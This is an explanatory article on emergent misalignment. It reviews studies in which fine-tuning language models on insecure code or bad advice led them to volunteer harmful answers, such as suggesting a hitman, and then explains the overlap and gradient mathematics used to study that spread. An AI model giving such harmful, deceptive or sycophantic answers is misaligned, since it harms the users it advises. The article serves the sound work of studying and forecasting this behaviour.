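# Shared representations and the transfer of unwanted behaviour between tasks in neural networks

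## The question and the concepts behind it

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further on a smaller dataset, usually to improve its performance on one task. This can also change how the network behaves on tasks that are not in the dataset. Researchers call this transfer, and some of it is unwanted.

A preprint in February 2025 drew attention to unwelcome transfer in large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT. It was later published in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including marital advice that suggested murder. The team named the effect emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that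 conflicts with human values, and "emergent" means that the effect shows up mainly in larger and more capable models. Nobody had predicted the effect. Do insecure code and harmful marital advice have something in common inside the network, and could a measurement have found it beforehand?

### The insecure-code experiment

Each of the 6,000 training examples paired an ordinary coding request with a reply that contained only insecure code, without comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the reply also gives everyone on the machine full access to the copy. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of held-out coding tasks, as intended. The team then asked it eight open questions. The model suggested looking for expired pills in the medicine cabinet to a user who complained of boredom, and hiring a hitman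 to a user who had had enough of their husband.

A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, answers below 30 on alignment counted as misaligned, and answers below 50 on coherence were excluded so that nonsense would not be counted as misalignment. By this measure, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, very low for the older GPT-3.5 and close to zero for the small GPT-4o-mini.

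These figures depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team had picked the eight questions after the fact because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6 per cent. In the published reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a referee for *Nature* put the rate on those questions at around 3 per cent or less for every other model in the manuscript. Betley and colleagues replied with higher figures for GPT-4.1 and argued that the exact size of the effect mattered less than its existence. That is a fair defence of a discovery, but it helps less with forecasting the effect, which requires a stable quantity to predict.

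Three control models narrow down the cause:

- A model trained on secure code, written in answer to the same 6,000 requests, did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough.
- A model trained to comply with harmful requests (a "jailbroken" model) did comply with them, but it did not volunteer harm in answer to innocent questions. The insecure-code models mostly showed the reverse pattern: they still refused explicit harmful requests. Loss of refusal is therefore a different effect.
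- A model trained on the very same insecure code, but with requests that openly asked for vulnerabilities, for instance for teaching purposes, also stayed clear of broad misalignment.

The teaching control is the most informative because the replies were identical and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the data matters, as well as the content of the replies. The control does not distinguish this from the referee's simpler explanation, that the benign wording of the requests keeps the model in a benign context and so stops the unwanted behaviour from spreading.

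The effect does not require code either. The team also trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences that a model had produced under an instruction to be evil. They left the instruction out of the training data, so its only trace was a surplus of numbers such as 666 and 911. Misalignment appeared again, most strongly when the test question had the same format as the training data. The insecure-code models also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer as Python code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice about health, law, careers, car maintenance and other subjects. Each of these datasets had a stronger effect than insecure code, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

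The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained twelve open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became reliably misaligned in both of two training runs. But Betley and colleagues cite follow-up work that found misalignment in much smaller models, some with half a billion parameters, after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. These results come from different tests, so they are hard to compare directly. Taken at face value, they suggest that how far misalignment spreads depends on the training task as well as the model, and a forecast would have to account for both.

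### What a forecast would have to do

Take a training task A and some other behaviour B. Train one copy of a model on A, and a second copy on harmless data that otherwise resemble A, as secure code resembles insecure code. Write r(B | A) for the rate at which the first copy shows the unwanted behaviour B, and r(B | A₀) for the rate in the second. The transfer from A to B is then

T(A→B) = r(B | A) − r(B | A₀).

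Suppose s(A, B) measures how much internal structure the two tasks share, and can be computed without looking at how the trained model behaves on B. The question is whether s predicts T, meaning that across many pairs of tasks, those that share more structure also tend to show more transfer. A single pair with high overlap and high transfer proves little, since two tasks may overlap by accident or because both are written in English. Most measures of overlap are also symmetric, so they cannot show whether transfer is stronger from A to B or from B to A, and it may well be stronger in one direction.

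B also needs a precise definition. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count a change as emergent misalignment only if the prompt and the harmful content both lie outside the training domain and the change is not merely a loss of competence. A model that has learned bad medical advice and then gives more of it does not qualify. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in different ways. A method that forecasts only the overall rate could therefore get it right even if the rate it implied for every individual behaviour was wrong.

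Developers cannot test a fine-tuned model for every behaviour, but they could choose which ones to test after training if they had a reliable forecast of which unwanted behaviours will transfer.

### Activations, directions and weights

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token. This list is called an activation, and a representation is the pattern that activations form over many inputs. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, which lets them use geometry to study the inside of a network.

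A direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers find the misalignment direction by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from the average activations on misaligned answers. Many behaviours vary in more than one way, so a single direction describes them poorly. For these, researchers use a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. For example, two arrows on a table top pointing different ways, not along the same line, can be combined to reach any point in the plane of the table. Subspace overlap runs from 0, where two subspaces are at right angles, to 1, where they coincide or one lies inside the other. The formulas are in the next section.

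A direction can be used in two ways. The first is to read from it with a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes an activation h, computes a weighted sum w·h + b, and labels the activation as, for instance, "lie" if the sum is positive. Researchers evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

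The other way is to change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v, so that h becomes h + αv. Ablation removes the component along v, so that, for v of length one, h becomes h − (h·v)v and the components orthogonal to v are unchanged. If the model's answers change, the direction has some causal influence on them. This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, but it is not yet evidence about training, because the model's weights stay fixed.

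Training changes the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer turns its input into its output. The weight update is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. Much of the work on emergent misalignment uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weight matrix W frozen and learn a small addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 32 (the setting that Schreiber and Goldstein used) has about 262,000, or 1.6 per cent as many. This reduces the computation needed for training, and it makes the update's geometry easier to study by confining the update to a subspace of at most 32 dimensions. Even rank 1, a single direction per matrix, can produce broad misalignment, according to follow-up work that Betley and colleagues cite.

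### What gets compared, and what counts as transfer

"The tasks share internal structure" can refer to three different objects.

To compare behaviours using activations, researchers extract a direction or subspace for each behaviour and measure the angle between them. The directions usually come from models that have already learned to misbehave, so researchers often cannot make the comparison until training is over.

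Researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on each task and check whether the two weight updates lie in the same part of weight space. Arturi and colleagues, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, found that updates from harmful fine-tuning tasks converge on a shared subspace of the weights in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A related method uses gradients, which give the direction in which one training example would push the weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this method to test whether insecure-code examples push the weights in the same direction as the harmful answers that models trained on those examples later produce.

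*Positions of the training data.* Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran the original model, before any harmful training, on the training prompts and a set of test prompts. They averaged the activations on the training prompts and measured how far each test prompt's activations lay from that average. This measure also uses activations, but they come from the untouched model, so researchers can compute it before they train anything.

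The word "transfer" is used just as loosely. It may mean that a probe trained on one kind of data also works on another, that ablating a direction found for one behaviour also changes another behaviour, or that training on one task changes behaviour on another, as in the insecure-code experiment. T(A→B) refers only to the last of these, training transfer, and one kind of transfer can occur without another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how models represent true and false statements, found that probes covering many domains detected falsehood broadly, but directions specific to one domain worked better for changing the model's behaviour.

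Studies nonetheless often measure one of these things and draw conclusions about another. Schreiber and Goldstein, for instance, cite a finding that misaligned activations share a single alignment direction with those of the base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 (where 1 means the same direction). They take this to explain why narrow training has effects across domains. But the similarity describes only activations, and testing whether greater similarity goes with more spread would require a separate measurement. The *Nature* referee similarly drew a conclusion about training from an ablation result. Earlier work had shown that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the referee argued that the spread of misalignment was therefore unsurprising. Betley and colleagues answered that refusing bad requests and volunteering harm are different behaviours,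 and their jailbroken control supported this.

There are three main views of why unwanted behaviour spreads. According to *Follow the Gradient*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) hold that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets moves a model towards one shared direction of general misalignment, because this broad solution is more stable and fits the data better than a narrow one. Li and colleagues dispute that such a direction exists across all datasets and hold that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that lie close to the training data in the original model. The third view is that overlap between subspaces is one factor among several, and that how strongly a subspace influences the model's final choice, such as refusing or complying, also matters. The ablation experiments in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) lend support to this view.

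## How overlap between two subspaces is measured

The angle between two directions is a single number, and its cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Subspaces need more than one number, because two planes can share a line and still differ in their other directions. These numbers are called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between two such vectors when each must be at right angles to the vector already chosen from its own subspace. Continuing this way gives k principal angles for two k-dimensional subspaces.

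### From prompts to principal angles

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* uses a typical version of the procedure to compare five kinds of request that a chatbot should refuse, such as requests for violence, pirated material or scams. The core steps are:

1. Put each request into two prompts that match except for the instruction. One instruction tells the model to comply, and the other tells it to follow safety policies strictly. Run the model on both, record the activation at the last token in one chosen layer, and subtract. The result is a contrast vector, Δᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻), and N requests give N of them.
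2. Centre the contrast vectors by subtracting their average from each.
3. Find the principal components, the directions along which the centred vectors vary most. Keep the top k (two, in this paper) as the columns of a matrix B. The columns have length one and are at right angles to each other.
4. Do the same for the other behaviour and multiply the two matrices: M = B_AᵀB_B. Each entry of this k-by-k matrix is the cosine between one basis direction of A and one of B.
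5. Compute the singular values of M, σ₁ to σₖ, which are the amounts by which M stretches space along its own perpendicular axes. They are the cosines of the principal angles.

The final step is necessary because a plane has infinitely many bases, and the choice of basis affects the entries of M but not its singular values. Björck and Golub described this way of computing the angles in 1973, and *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the weights of language models.

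Subspace overlap is the mean of the squared cosines:

overlap(A, B) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / k.

### One pair of planes, several scores

In a space with three axes, e₁, e₂ and e₃, plane A contains e₁ and e₂. Plane B contains e₁ and the vector ½e₂ + (√3/2)e₃, which is 60 degrees away from e₂. The planes meet along e₁, like two pages of an open book at the spine. Multiplying their bases gives a matrix M with 1 and ½ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees.

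Several formulas turn these angles into a single score. The cosine of the smallest angle is 1, the same score that identical planes would get. The mean cosine is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the mean squared cosine is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The table also gives scores for two other pairs of planes, and the average scores for random planes in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for activations.

| Principal angles | Cosine of smallest angle | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine | Mean angle |
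|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60° | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 30° |
| 45° and 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 45° |
| 0° and 90° | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 45° |
| Random planes | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 89° |

Published papers measure overlap differently. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of unsafe content in image generators, uses the mean squared cosine, as does *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses the mean cosine to compare how a model represents answers in two languages, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses it to compare different kinds of sycophancy. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports the mean angle. A value of 0.6 on one measure is therefore not comparable to 0.6 on another, and converting between these averages requires the individual angles.

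An average can also hide whether two subspaces share a direction. Two planes with principal angles of 45 and 45 degrees have the same mean squared cosine as two planes with angles of 0 and 90 degrees, but the second pair share one direction exactly and are otherwise perpendicular. If all misbehaviour ran along one shared direction, the angles should look like those of the second pair. Readers cannot check whether they do when a paper reports only the average.

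An overlap score can also hide a difference in size between the subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides the sum of squared cosines by the dimension of the smaller subspace, so the score is 1 whenever the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. A single direction inside a 16-dimensional subspace scores 1, even though the other 15 dimensions are orthogonal to that direction.

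### Why beating chance proves little

If A is a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, its expected overlap with a random subspace B is k/d. The axes can be chosen so that the first k lie in A. For a random vector of length one, the squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The part of the vector inside A therefore has an average squared length of k/d. Overlap is the average of this squared length over the basis vectors of B, so its expected value is also k/d. For k = 2 and d = 4,096, that is about 0.0005. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* reports overlaps of 0.0005 to 0.0008 for random subspaces generated as a check, as the formula predicts for its models.

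The overlap expected by chance in a high-dimensional space is so small that almost any measured overlap exceeds it. Papers often report overlap as a multiple of chance, but the multiple depends on the measure used. In 4,096 dimensions, two planes with principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees overlap 1,280 times as much as chance by mean squared cosine, but only about 42 times as much by mean cosine.

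The more serious problem is that two tasks in the same network are likely to overlap more than random subspaces do. In *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned copies of one image network on eight tasks: recognising handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs, car models, textures, scenes and two sets of aerial images. For each task, Xia took the 16 input directions on which the weight update acts most strongly in each weight matrix. The mean overlap between tasks was 0.179, against 0.018 for random subspaces. Handwritten digits and scenes, one of the two least similar pairs, still overlapped at 0.130, about seven times chance. That overlap is poor evidence that a network trained on digits has learned something about scenes.

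A likely reason is that networks do not use all their dimensions equally. If every update lay within the same 90 dimensions, random 16-dimensional subspaces of those 90 would have an overlap of 16/90, or 0.178, which is almost exactly Xia's figure. There is no evidence that the updates are confined in this way, but the example shows how overlap can be many times the chance level without any link between particular tasks.

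Xia's scores are informative for comparing pairs of tasks, because related tasks overlapped more than unrelated ones. The highest overlap, 0.338, was between handwritten digits and house numbers. Traffic signs and house numbers came next at 0.278, followed by the two sets of aerial images at 0.272. These scores were on a scale that started at 0.130, not at 0.018.

### Stricter controls

The best baseline to use instead of random subspaces is harmless training that otherwise resembles the harmful training. To test whether insecure code and bad medical advice share something harmful, researchers can train one more copy of the model on secure code and another on sound medical advice, then measure the overlap between those two. The harmless pair has the same starting model, subject matter and data format as the harmful pair, so only overlap beyond that of the harmless pair is evidence of shared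 harmfulness.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Nadaf computed the cosine between the first step of fine-tuning on each of several datasets and the direction in weight space that most increases a model's preference for misaligned answers. Insecure code scored 0.0192, more than 6,000 times the score of a random direction, but harmless chat scored 0.0233. The informative comparison was with the same insecure code presented as teaching material. The original version scored higher in 69 per cent of prompt groups, by a margin of about 7 per cent of what the two had in common. These are cosines between single directions, not subspace overlaps, but relying on a random baseline can mislead in the same way for both.

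*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* uses subspaces from independently trained models as a control, alongside random ones. This accounts for the architecture and extraction method. It is probably still a weaker control than a matched fine-tune, because networks trained from different starting points need not use the same coordinates, so their subspaces may overlap little more than they would by chance.

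Shuffling labels takes less compute because it needs no extra training. Researchers randomly reassign the examples to behaviours, repeat the procedure many times and count how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data. The shuffle has to mix examples between behaviours, because swapping the positive and negative prompts within a pair only reverses the contrast vector, which leaves the subspace unchanged if the vectors aren't centred.

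Another option is to run the same procedure on a contrast unrelated to harm. Nadaf extracted four-dimensional "persona" subspaces from an ordinary chat model by telling it that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, in each of four subject areas. These subspaces overlapped across subjects at 0.513, or 657 times chance. Subspaces for writing style, extracted the same way, overlapped at 0.801. Nadaf argues that this comparison is unfair to persona, because a formal tone looks much the same in medicine as in code, and so tests instead whether the shared persona subspace lies inside the shared style subspace. Their overlap was 0.182, below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance. This is good evidence that the shared persona structure is mostly something other than style. The 657-fold figure still doesn't show anything specific to persona, because the overlap for style was about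 1,000 times chance.

Finally, researchers can remove whatever all tasks have in common and measure what is left. Abdali and Cameron (2026), in *JIVEAdapter*, build this into training by writing the weight update for task t as

ΔWₜ = J + Iₜ,

where J is the same for every task and Iₜ is specific to one task, with output directions at right angles to those of J. Their aim is efficient fine-tuning, but the split also makes it possible to compute what share of a task's update lies in the common part. Two tasks whose updates lie mostly in J will overlap heavily, and so will every other pair.

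Xia merged the eight image networks into one by adding up their weight updates. TIES-Merging, a standard method that works on individual weights, reached an average accuracy of 77.6 per cent. Removing from each update the directions that the other tasks used raised this to 89.5 per cent. Removing one set of directions common to all eight tasks achieved about three quarters of that gain, reaching 86.5 per cent, so most of the benefit did not require knowing which tasks overlapped.

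This control can also remove too much. If several harmful tasks share a misalignment direction and the common part is estimated from those tasks alone, the control will remove the direction it was meant to test. The set of tasks used to estimate the common part should include many harmless ones.

### Choices that change the result

Even with good controls, the overlap score depends on researchers' choices, most obviously the number of dimensions, k. Chance overlap grows in proportion to k, and when k equals d, both subspaces fill the whole space and so overlap perfectly. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* chose k = 2 after ablating subspaces of different sizes in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Ablating one dimension had too little effect on the category the subspace came from, while ablating three affected other categories more, on average, than that category.

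Measured overlap also depends on the layer. In the paper's larger models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, overlap was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle and late ones. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model works out questions about months, weekdays and hours. They searched for the subspace in which swapping activations between two prompts changes the answer as expected, rather than using principal components. Overlap between the subspaces for different tasks peaked at layers similar to those where the swaps worked. That is reassuring, but because overlap varies by layer, the choice of layer can make two behaviours look more or less related, and an average over all layers may hide the overlap that matters.

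Activations also differ from token to token. The activation at the last token of a prompt holds much of what determines the next word, because the model is about to start its answer there. An average over the whole prompt can pick up information from other tokens but may dilute it, so *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses both the last-token activation and the average. Nadaf instead averaged over the response tokens and kept the response identical in the two conditions, so that only the description of the speaker differed.

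Centring changes what the overlap describes. It subtracts the average contrast vector, which is the typical difference between the two conditions. The misalignment direction is itself an average difference of this kind. The remaining components show how the contrast varies from one prompt to another, so two behaviours could have the same average direction and still score close to zero after centring. Without centring, a large average will tend to dominate the first component. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which compares how fine-tuning changes activations on training and test prompts, adds the average back to the principal components before scoring them, and also scores the average alone. The second score shows how much of the similarity the average can account for by itself.

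The prompts can create overlap by themselves. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, every request ended with the question "Should you comply?", and the same two instructions produced the contrast in all five categories. Because the change in wording was identical, similar contrasts would be expected. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap between categories was 0.833 and fell to 0.667 after the researchers removed variance related to the choice between refusing and complying. The lower figure is still high, but part of it may also come from the template. Repeating the measurement with differently worded instructions for each category would show how much.

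### Applying the measure to weight updates

A weight update is a matrix, so its directions come from the matrix itself and need no prompts. Its singular value decomposition describes what the update does to an activation x:

ΔW x = σ₁u₁(v₁·x) + σ₂u₂(v₂·x) + …

Each term adds a multiple of an output direction u, and the multiple depends on how far x points along an input direction v. Researchers take the top r directions for each task, compute the overlap as before for each weight matrix, and then average the results. *Domain Arithmetic* (2026), which studies models that control robots, does this layer by layer and finds that updates for the same task align strongly across environments.

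Each matrix has two overlaps, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. Xia uses input directions, while Abdali and Cameron separate common from individual parts on the output side. The choice could matter a great deal for unwanted behaviour. Suppose that insecure code and bad medical advice teach a model to move its activations in the same harmful direction, but in response to quite different prompts. The updates would then overlap in their outputs but not in their inputs, so a shared misalignment direction should show up mainly on the output side. If misbehaviour instead spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, the input overlap is the more natural one to measure.

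Comparing the updates rather than the full weights is important because two fine-tuned copies of a model inherit nearly everything from the original, so their full weights will look alike whatever the tasks were. Jin and colleagues measured how far fine-tuned weight matrices had rotated from the original ones. They found almost the same angles after training on worked examples as after reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a reward, and concluded that both rotate the weights in virtually the same way. Similar angles are not enough to show this, because two matrices can each be 25 degrees away from the original and have moved in different directions. Testing the conclusion would require comparing the two updates directly.

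Chance levels also tend to be higher for weights, because the subspaces are larger relative to the space. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) derives an expected similarity of 0.143 between the weights of two random attention heads (components that move information between tokens), each with 128 dimensions in a space of 768. The same value would be striking in an activation study with k = 2. In low-rank adapters, one of the two thin matrices usually starts with random values. If two training runs start from the same random values, their updates may overlap on the input side for that reason alone.

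A large weight update can have little effect. If ordinary prompts produce activations with almost no component along v₁, the first term contributes almost nothing, even if σ₁ is large. Activation measurements avoid this problem because they come from prompts, but they depend on which prompts researchers choose. Weight updates also exist only after training, so they are more useful for explaining transfer between two tasks than for predicting it.

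### Direction and sign

Overlap is symmetric because swapping A and B transposes M, which leaves its singular values unchanged. It therefore cannot capture one-way effects like those in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, where ablating one category of refusal could change another, but ablating the second had little effect on the first.

An asymmetric measure is easy to construct. Xia computed how much of the norm (overall size) of one task's weight update lies in the top 16 directions of another task. The share was 30.7 per cent for handwritten digits in the directions of scenes, and 23.8 per cent for scenes in the directions of digits. These shares differ because the digit update is more concentrated, with 83.7 per cent of its norm in its own top 16 directions, against 50.1 per cent for scenes. The overlap score, which is symmetric, is 0.130 for this pair. *Keep It CALM*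 uses a similar measure for text prompts, the share of a prompt's squared length that lies in a given subspace. Neither study was designed to test whether such shares predict the direction of transfer.

Overlap also ignores sign. A weight update and its exact opposite span the same subspace, so their overlap is 1, even though one might make a model more sycophantic and the other less. The cosine between two updates, treated as vectors, keeps the sign. In Xia's data it averaged 0.083 and correlated with overlap at 0.84 across the 28 pairs of tasks, so the two measures mostly agreed on which tasks were similar. Studies that compare probes usually use cosines too, sometimes adjusted for how much activations vary in each direction.

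Even when the sign is known, two tasks may use a shared direction for compatible or conflicting purposes. Xia found this when applying the merging method to RoBERTa-large, a language network, after fine-tuning it on eight text tasks. The updates overlapped at 0.142, close to the 0.179 for images. Removing the overlapping directions had helped greatly with images, but here it cut the average score to 31.4, compared with 59.7 for simply adding scaled-down updates. Adding the updates at full size scored only 39.8, so scaling accounted for part of the gap, but Xia could not explain the rest.

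## Why training on one task changes behaviour on another

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on the current examples. The network uses the same weights for all other inputs, so its outputs on those can change too. In the simplest case, a short calculation gives the exact size of the change.

### One training step

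Suppose that a network turns each input x into a list of features h(x), that these features stay fixed, and that only the last step can learn. The output is a weighted sum, f(x) = w·h(x). Train the network on one example A with target y_A, using the squared loss ½(y_A − f(A))², and write e_A = y_A − f(A) for the error. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −e_A h_A, so one step at learning rate η adds η e_A h_A to w. The output on any other input B then changes by

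Δf(B) = η × e_A × (h_A · h_B).

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the output on A is too low by 1, and both feature vectors have length one. If the cosine between the vectors is 0.8, one training step on A raises the output on A by 0.1 and the output on B by 0.08. If the output on A were too high by 1 instead, the step would lower the output on B by 0.08. If the cosine is 0, the output on B does not change.

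For a given error on A, the overlap determines the size of the change on B, and the sign of the error determines the direction of the change, at least when the overlap is positive. The formula does not include the target for B, so whether the change is unwanted depends on B. A rise of 0.08 improves the output on B if it was too low but makes it worse if it was already right.

Lowering the learning rate does not reduce the total change on B if training continues until A is learned. In the example, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error on A, so the successive changes on B are 0.08, 0.072, 0.0648 and so on, which add up to 0.8, or 80 per cent of the change on A. At a rate of 0.01, each step is smaller and training takes more steps, but the total is the same.

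### Two factors inside a network

In a real network the features change as well, because training alters the weight matrices that produce them. A weight matrix W takes an activation h and produces Wh. During training, the backpropagation algorithm also computes a signal δ, which records how much the network's final output would change if each entry of Wh changed slightly. The gradient of the output with respect to W is the product δhᵀ. For two examples, the inner product of the gradients is

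⟨δ_A h_Aᵀ, δ_B h_Bᵀ⟩ = (h_A · h_B) × (δ_A · δ_B).

The first factor is the activation overlap from the simple case. The second measures whether a change in this layer's output would move the two final outputs in the same direction. Suppose again that all the vectors have length one and the activations have a cosine of 0.8. If the δ vectors have a cosine of 0.5, the product is 0.4. If they are at right angles, it is 0, and if they are opposite, it is −0.8. Transfer through this matrix can therefore be zero or negative even when the activations overlap heavily.

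The same structure appears in knowledge editing, where researchers change single facts in a model by adding small updates to its weights. In *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), the interaction between two such updates is also a product of two overlaps. The paper warns that orthogonal updates do not by themselves guarantee that the model's other behaviour is unchanged. Two edits that do not affect each other can still both disturb a third behaviour.

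These factors correspond to the two overlaps of a weight update described in the previous section. A single training step on A changes W along the input direction h_A and the output direction δ_A, so a study that compares only input directions measures only one of the two factors. In a prompt with many tokens, each token contributes its own product δhᵀ, and the inner product of two prompts' gradients is a sum over all pairs of tokens. Averaging the activations over a prompt discards the information about which h was paired with which δ.

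### The neural tangent kernel

Adding up these products over all the weight matrices gives one number for each pair of inputs:

K(A, B) = Σ (h_A · h_B) × (δ_A · δ_B), with one term per matrix.

This is the neural tangent kernel, K(A, B), apart from similar terms for any other trainable parameters. For a small step, the change on B is approximately η × e_A × K(A, B), which is the simple formula with K in place of the feature overlap. Terms from different layers can have opposite signs and cancel, so even a layer with high overlap on both sides may not produce any transfer overall.

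The same reasoning applies to a language model, except that the output is a score for every token in the vocabulary, K becomes a matrix, and the error is the gap between the target and the predicted probabilities. K is hard to compute for these models because each gradient has as many entries as the model has trainable weights, often billions. Activation overlap takes much less computation, but it leaves out half of each term.

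Before anyone had described emergent misalignment, researchers used this geometry to study catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill while a network learns a new one. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, cites several methods from 2017 to 2020 that restrict each new update to reduce interference with earlier tasks. It also cites Doan and colleagues, who analysed forgetting in 2021 using a matrix of overlaps derived from the tangent kernel.

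More overlap between tasks does not always cause more forgetting. Suppose the network with fixed features starts at w = 0 and is trained to output 1 on B, then to output 1 on A, where the cosine between their features is c. After training on B, the output on A is already c, so correcting the remaining error of 1 − c changes the output on B by c(1 − c). This change is largest, at 0.25, when c is 0.5. It is 0 when c is 0, because the tasks share nothing, and when c is 1, because training on B has already taught the network A.

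If the target on A is −1 instead, the damage is c(1 + c), which keeps growing as the overlap grows. So how damage changes with overlap can depend on whether the two tasks call for compatible outputs, which cannot be determined from the overlap alone.

### When a change elsewhere is unavoidable

The kernel describes one small step. Awasthi and colleagues prove a result about the whole of fine-tuning, for a model with m training examples and any set of evaluation inputs. They call the change in the model's outputs on the evaluation inputs "spillover" and define it as half the mean squared change. Their theorem gives a lower bound:

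spillover ≥ c′ × (γ × ‖r₀‖ / σ)².

Here ‖r₀‖ is the size of the initial errors on the training examples, σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of training gradients, and c′ is a constant that does not depend on the model. The full version also has a factor for the scale of the outputs, which is set to 1 here. The overlap γ measures how strongly the outputs on the evaluation inputs respond when the weights move in a direction that is a combination of the training gradients. It is the smallest root-mean-square response to a movement of length one in any such direction.

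The argument is easiest to follow when the model is linear in its weights:

1. To remove the errors on the training examples, the weights must move by at least ‖r₀‖/σ.
2. Gradient descent moves the weights only along combinations of the training gradients.
3. Any movement along those combinations changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ times its length.

The bound is the product of the two quantities. In the worked example with cosine 0.8, γ is 0.8 and both ‖r₀‖ and σ are 1, so the output on B must change by at least 0.8, and it changed by exactly 0.8. Most of the proof shows that the argument still holds when the gradients shift slightly during training.

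This result holds only under several assumptions. The loss is the squared error, and gradient descent fits the training examples completely. There are far fewer examples than weights, and the examples' gradients are linearly independent. The gradients must also change slowly as the weights move, and the initial errors must be small enough that the weights stay close to where they started. Researchers call this the lazy regime. Fine-tuning a language model on thousands of examples with a different loss may or may not resemble this regime.

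The bound is also less useful for emergent misalignment, where the training set is large and the evaluation questions are few. Because γ is the response in the least sensitive direction, adding training examples can only lower it, which weakens the bound. With few enough evaluation inputs, the bound falls to zero. The insecure-code experiment used 6,000 training examples and eight main questions. If each example and each question has the same number of outputs, some combination of the training gradients leaves all eight answers unchanged to first order, so the theorem cannot guarantee that any of them will change. The theorem guarantees a change when overlap is high, but it does not rule one out when overlap is low.

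Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial models. They drew inputs from two populations, each lying near a six-dimensional subspace, and varied how many directions the subspaces shared, from none to all six. After training a model on both populations, they fine-tuned it on 32 altered examples from the first and measured the spillover, meaning the change on the second. In the linear model, average spillover rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six shared. In a model with an attention layer, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. Penalizing changes to the weights reduced how far they moved from their starting values, but spillover was still large when the subspaces had a large overlap.

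A second experiment was meant to rule out distance between inputs as the explanation for spillover. The two populations had the same centre, but the second was more spread out, so its inputs lay further from the training examples. Spillover grew with distance. This is weaker evidence against distance than it looks, because stretching the inputs also makes their feature vectors longer, and the inner product h_A · h_B grows with length even when the angle stays the same. Most language models rescale their activations before each layer, which largely removes such differences in length. The experiment does show that predictions of spillover based on the distance between raw inputs can be wrong.

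### Overlap with safety-sensitive weights

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, apply the same kind of reasoning to language models that lose their safety training. They start from the observation that fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model comply with harmful requests. This is puzzling because safety appears to depend on a small part of the weights, and in a space with billions of dimensions an unrelated update should be almost at right angles to any small subspace.

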